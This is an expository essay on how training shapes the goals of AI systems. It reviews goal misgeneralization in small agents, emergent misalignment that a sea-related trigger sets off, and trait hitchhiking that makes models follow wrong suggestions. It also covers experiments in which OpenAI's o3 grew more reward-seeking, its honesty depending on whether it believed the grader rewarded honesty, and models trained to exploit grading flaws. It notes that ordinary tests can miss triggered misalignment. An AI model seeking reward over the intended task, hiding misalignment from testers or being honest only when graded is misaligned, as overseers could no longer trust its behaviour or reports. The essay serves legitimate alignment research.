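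The saving is probably much smaller, because a model that dropped honesty as a goal would still need the concept of honesty to understand people. It would save only the parameters that connect the concept to its choices. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to give each one a different label. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a goal of average complexity takes 50 of the model's trillion parameters.

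The effect of a 50-bit difference in simplicity depends on how training works. Under a simplicity prior, it gives odds of about 10^15 to 1 in favor of the simpler goal. If training instead favors simpler goals only because they free up capacity, 50 parameters out of a trillion should hardly matter. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity, and he suspects that the differences in simplicity between goals are very small.

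A strong simplicity bias could also produce goals unrelated to the training tasks. If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training might give a model that goal even if every task had been about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this and expects goals to bear some relation to what mattered in training. Experiments with small agents can test whether they do.

### Targets that coincide in training

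The best-known early case used a video game called CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. This is the same ambiguity as cell 37 and the charger, except that here the agent's behavior ruled out one target, the coin. That behavior doesn't show whether the agent had an outcome goal of being at the right-hand end or only an action rule of moving right.

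Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem with many more agents. They trained small image-processing networks to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze that was new every time. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and -0.1 for every other step. The objects came in three colors and four shapes, making 12 possible targets. They trained one agent on each target, then trained copies of these agents in a second stage on a red or black target, for a total of 108 agents.

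Each test maze contained two objects. With an extra color and two extra shapes, there were 24 objects and 276 pairs, and each agent faced each pair 100 times. Training had not required any consistent preference between two objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the difference between two scores determined how often an agent chose one over the other, as in noisy rationality. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

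An agent trained to reach a red cross could have learned to reach red things, crosses, or any object. "Any object" is the shortest to state, but an agent with that target would not consistently prefer objects that resemble the one it trained on. Brown and Young's agents did, and shape influenced their choices more than color did. This agrees with earlier findings about the type of network they used, so the result depends on what is easy for that network to learn. The result counts against using the length of an English description to predict what an agent will learn, though Brown and Young did not measure program length, parameter volume or weight size.

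The agent's preferences also depended on its training history. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When both targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring already values red, so it has less reason to learn about rings. Reversing the order could change the agent's final preferences significantly. The simplest goal compatible with all the training would be the same in either order, so simplicity alone cannot explain these results.

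Of the experiments on trained models discussed here, this one gives the best evidence of outcome goals. The agents found their way to particular objects through mazes they had never seen, and a short list of scores predicted most of their choices. However, the scores come from behavior. Brown and Young also built a model that uses a few hidden variables to predict an agent's preferences from its training history, but those variables are part of their model and don't show that the network itself stores a value for crosses.

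### Narrow and general changes in language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. If all the examples show harmful behavior in one area, the model could learn to behave badly only in that area or in general. Researchers call the general bad behavior emergent misalignment.

Qureshi describes an experiment from AI researcher Owain Evans's work that produced something in between. A model fine-tuned on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes behaved normally in most conversations but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even when the topic had nothing to do with food. Both the condition and the bad behavior were broader than the training examples, which were all recipes.

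A toy calculation that uses weight size as the measure of simplicity shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's tendency to give a harmful answer is the sum of up to three numbers, all of which start at zero. The first applies to every prompt, the second only to prompts that mention the sea, and the third only to prompts for a recipe. Training on harmful seafood recipes requires the three numbers to add up to 1. The smallest change that does this, measured by the sum of squares, makes each of them a third. Adding normal recipes that don't mention the sea also requires the first and third numbers to add up to 0. The smallest change that fits both sets of examples sets the sea number to 1 and leaves the other two at 0.

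| Prompt | Tendency after harmful seafood recipes only | Tendency after normal recipes as well |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a seafood recipe | 1 | 1 |
| Asks for a cake recipe | 2/3 | 0 |
| Asks about sailing | 2/3 | 1 |
| Asks about taxes | 1/3 | 0 |

With seafood recipes alone, a purely general change and a purely sea-related one each have a sum of squares of 1, while the mixture has a sum of 1/3. The smallest change therefore spreads some of the harm everywhere. The normal recipes remove the harm from ordinary tests and concentrate it on sea-related ones. A real network has far more features, perhaps including one specifically for seafood recipes, which would account for part of the change.

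Program length gives a similar answer for a different reason. "Give harmful answers" is shorter than "give harmful answers about the sea," but the normal recipes contradict the shorter rule. Under either measure, whether general misalignment is the easier solution depends on which examples the training data include. The sea experiment shows a broad disposition with a trigger, but it gives no evidence that the model was trying to bring about a particular state of the world.

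Tests can miss misalignment if they never include the prompts that trigger it. According to Qureshi, several interventions made models look almost entirely aligned under ordinary testing, but the misalignment often came back when a prompt resembled the context in which the model had learned it.

Another of Evans's experiments shows that a short description of training data can miss what a model learns from it. Researchers taught a model to prefer owls and had it generate number sequences that looked meaningless. Training another model on such sequences can pass on the preference, even though a short description of the numbers would not mention owls. This preference is also a disposition, since a model can favor owls in its answers without planning to increase the number of owls.

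Desirable traits might spread as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models in traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, in realistic situations from health, science, education and other areas. They wanted to know whether the training would also improve behavior outside those situations, which would mean the models had acquired a broad disposition. Even then, the improvement wouldn't show that a model has a goal about outcomes, because a model that wants people to be well informed and one that only follows a rule to be truthful could behave equally well in new situations.

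The sea experiment suggests that a trait should spread when the training examples give the model no reason to learn an exception. The experiment paired bad examples with good ones that differed from them in an obvious way, so a model could learn when to behave badly. Training on many areas provides no such cue if the same trait earns reward in all of them, so on this explanation the model should learn a broad disposition.

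### What reward carries along with it

Training can also spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that answer. The change in how common the trait is, on average, is then

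ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. This is the Price equation, without a term for traits whose definition changes during training. The reward function doesn't have to mention the trait. It is enough that answers with the trait also tend to have something that the reward function does pay for.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. In different runs the suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question. They then measured how much wrong suggestions influenced the model on 512 other questions. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half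 the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Throughout training, the change in this influence closely followed the Price equation.

The arithmetic of guessing explains much of this. Suppose a model can't do the calculation and picks one of four options at random. Suppose also that one update multiplies the probability of the correct answer by 1.3 and of each wrong answer by 0.9, so the four probabilities still sum to 1.

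| Accuracy of suggestions | Chance of being right if the answer matches the suggestion | Chance of being right otherwise | Share of answers that match after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 23.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 27.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 8% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% | 3% | 31.5% |

The share starts at 25 percent in every row. At 50 percent accuracy, agreeing with the suggestion triples the chance of being right, so rewarding correct answers also rewards agreement.

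The experiment shows a broad disposition to follow suggestions. This could come from wanting to please the user, or from wanting to answer correctly and having learned to trust suggestions. This is the familiar problem of distinguishing wants from beliefs. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about any of the four measures of simplicity, because the covariance explains the change without them.

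Soubki and colleagues also ran a smaller simulation with 8,192 combinations of prompts and answers. They found that a trait became more or less common according to its correlation with reward, but could not spread if no answer displayed it.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a more general skill. Its models play games in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works but sometimes fails. With training, the models learned to switch tools more often when switching increased reward and less often when it didn't, even though most of the rewarded games were won with the familiar tool, which might have taught them to rely on it too much. On new problems, training closed between 74 and 95 percent of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy.

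"Always use the key" is a shorter rule than "use the key, then try something else if it fails," but the models learned the longer one because it earned more reward. When successful switches were too rare in training, however, the models used their original habit more and did worse than before. The successful models learned an action rule that applied across problems. This doesn't show that they had a goal of getting chests open, because following the rule is enough to produce the same choices.

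*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One plausible pressure is variety in the training environments, which should make general strategies, such as working out what earns reward, more common.

The reasoning resembles Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, in which training divides a fixed budget among many environments. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, divided evenly. With ten environments, 100 updates improve a trick that works in only one of them. With 500 environments, only two updates improve that trick, while all 1,000 can still improve a strategy that works everywhere. The general strategy's advantage comes from using updates from every environment, though it will often also be shorter to describe than 500 tricks.

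Even if training in varied environments favors strategies that work broadly, a broad strategy isn't the same as a goal. Careful arithmetic and checking whether a tool has failed are useful in many environments, but neither is a goal. Telling whether a model is seeking reward requires a situation in which reward and the intended task conflict.

### Separating the grader from the task

A model whose goal is to do its task behaves the same as one whose goal is to satisfy its grader, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI describe this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) and distinguish the two goals by changing what a model believes about its grader.

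Their method uses two ways of writing computer code that do the same job, list comprehensions and for-loops. They make two copies of a model and train each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, while another authority, such as the developer, wants for-loops. The other copy reads the reverse. Both copies then get ordinary programming tasks. If f is the use of list comprehensions, the measure is

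grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it and the developer doesn't − rate of f when the developer prefers it and the grader doesn't.

For example, if one copy uses list comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, the gap is 50 points. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100, one that always followed the developer would have −100, and one that ignored both would have 0.

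The second authority is included to rule out other explanations. If a model learned only that graders like list comprehensions and began to use them, it might have inferred that users like them too, or the mere mention of list comprehensions in the documents might have made it more likely to write them. Here the documents mention both styles, and the model has to choose whose preference to follow.

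Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early versions to late ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed comparatively flat and near zero, so a general increase in obedience does not explain the growth.

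The effect extended beyond coding style to honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't finish its task without it. In another, the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty than the early version's did. An observer who saw the late version only when it expected a reward for honesty could have concluded that it valued honesty.

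Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. They trained three models to favor the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the measure identified the right authority each time. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit flaws in grading. In one, the grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The other changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had not adopted such exploits as strongly.

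Reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this stage of training, and did not find the effect. The two training runs differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the finding about o3.

This method avoids part of the identifiability problem. An observer of one policy cannot tell which goal produced it, but Højmark's team creates two policies from a single model by giving it opposite beliefs. If the goal stays the same, the difference in behavior provides information about it. The goal could change too, because training on documents adjusts the same weights that determine the model's goals. The checks on models with known tendencies are the main reason to trust the method.

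The growing gap rules out a fixed habit of writing code in one style. It shows a broad disposition to do what the grader rewards, whatever that may be, but it doesn't show that the model has an outcome goal. A model that wanted a high score as a state of the world should also use other means to get it, such as altering the record of its score. The coding tests don't check for this, and a model that only followed a rule of doing what the grader likes would produce the same gap.

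The gap also doesn't show why a model cares about its grader. Højmark and colleagues say that a reward-seeker may value approval for its own sake or use it to protect another objective, for example by avoiding modification, and their definition covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also consider several nearby motivations, which carry different risks. For example, a model that wanted to be deployed could please its grader just as reliably as one that wanted a high score.

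### Looking inside the model

If several motivations fit a model's behavior, its internal activity might show which is right. Højmark and colleagues cite two reports by Anthropic on its Claude models. In one, a monitor of a model's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5 percent of a sample of training episodes. The other found that a later model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behavior.

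These findings are about what the models represent, and a model can represent something without having it as a goal. Carlsmith argues that any capable model will need concepts such as honesty and reward to understand its situation. Evidence of a goal would have to show how one of these concepts guides the model's choices. This would be easiest if a network stored its goal separately from its picture of the world and its planning procedure, but he doubts that real networks are so neatly organized.

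The code of Alice, Armstrong and Mindermann's poker player, shows what such evidence might look like. Her full house loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. If every hand were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 990, but he has been betting very confidently. Two short programs make her call, one to win his money and the other to flatter him by losing:

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants to flatter Bob |
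|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | The cards | Bob's behavior |
| Calls if the chance is | Above 50 percent | Below 50 percent |
| Decision here | Calls | Calls |

The programs are almost the same length, so simplicity doesn't help to choose between them. Reading the code does, but only if its labels are accurate, as Armstrong and Mindermann warn. Suppose the function that estimates Alice's chances from Bob's behavior has its output reversed, so that a low number means he is probably bluffing. Without any change to the lines that make the decision, the program that seemed to be trying to lose would then call when Alice was likely to win, and would be trying to win Bob's money.

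Watching Alice in other games, such as ones where she already knows Bob's hand, might settle the matter in practice. But Armstrong and Mindermann add that people who judge each other in this way already rely on many normative assumptions.

Researchers who study language models have the same difficulty with labels. In a separate experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked a model's internal features while training it on arithmetic word problems. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into simpler parts. Training can change how a network represents a concept, and a measurement that worked at the start may then pick up something else. To prevent this, they trained only the layers after the point of measurement, so that the same input would always produce the same reading.

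This precaution keeps the measurement stable, but it can't guarantee that someone labeled the feature correctly. Training could also change how later layers use the feature. As in Alice's two programs, a network could calculate the same number before and after training but respond to it in the opposite way afterward. A change in how often a feature appears is therefore evidence about a trait, but it isn't enough to show an outcome goal or a broad disposition. To find a goal, researchers would also have to change the feature and see whether the model chose different means to reach the same result.
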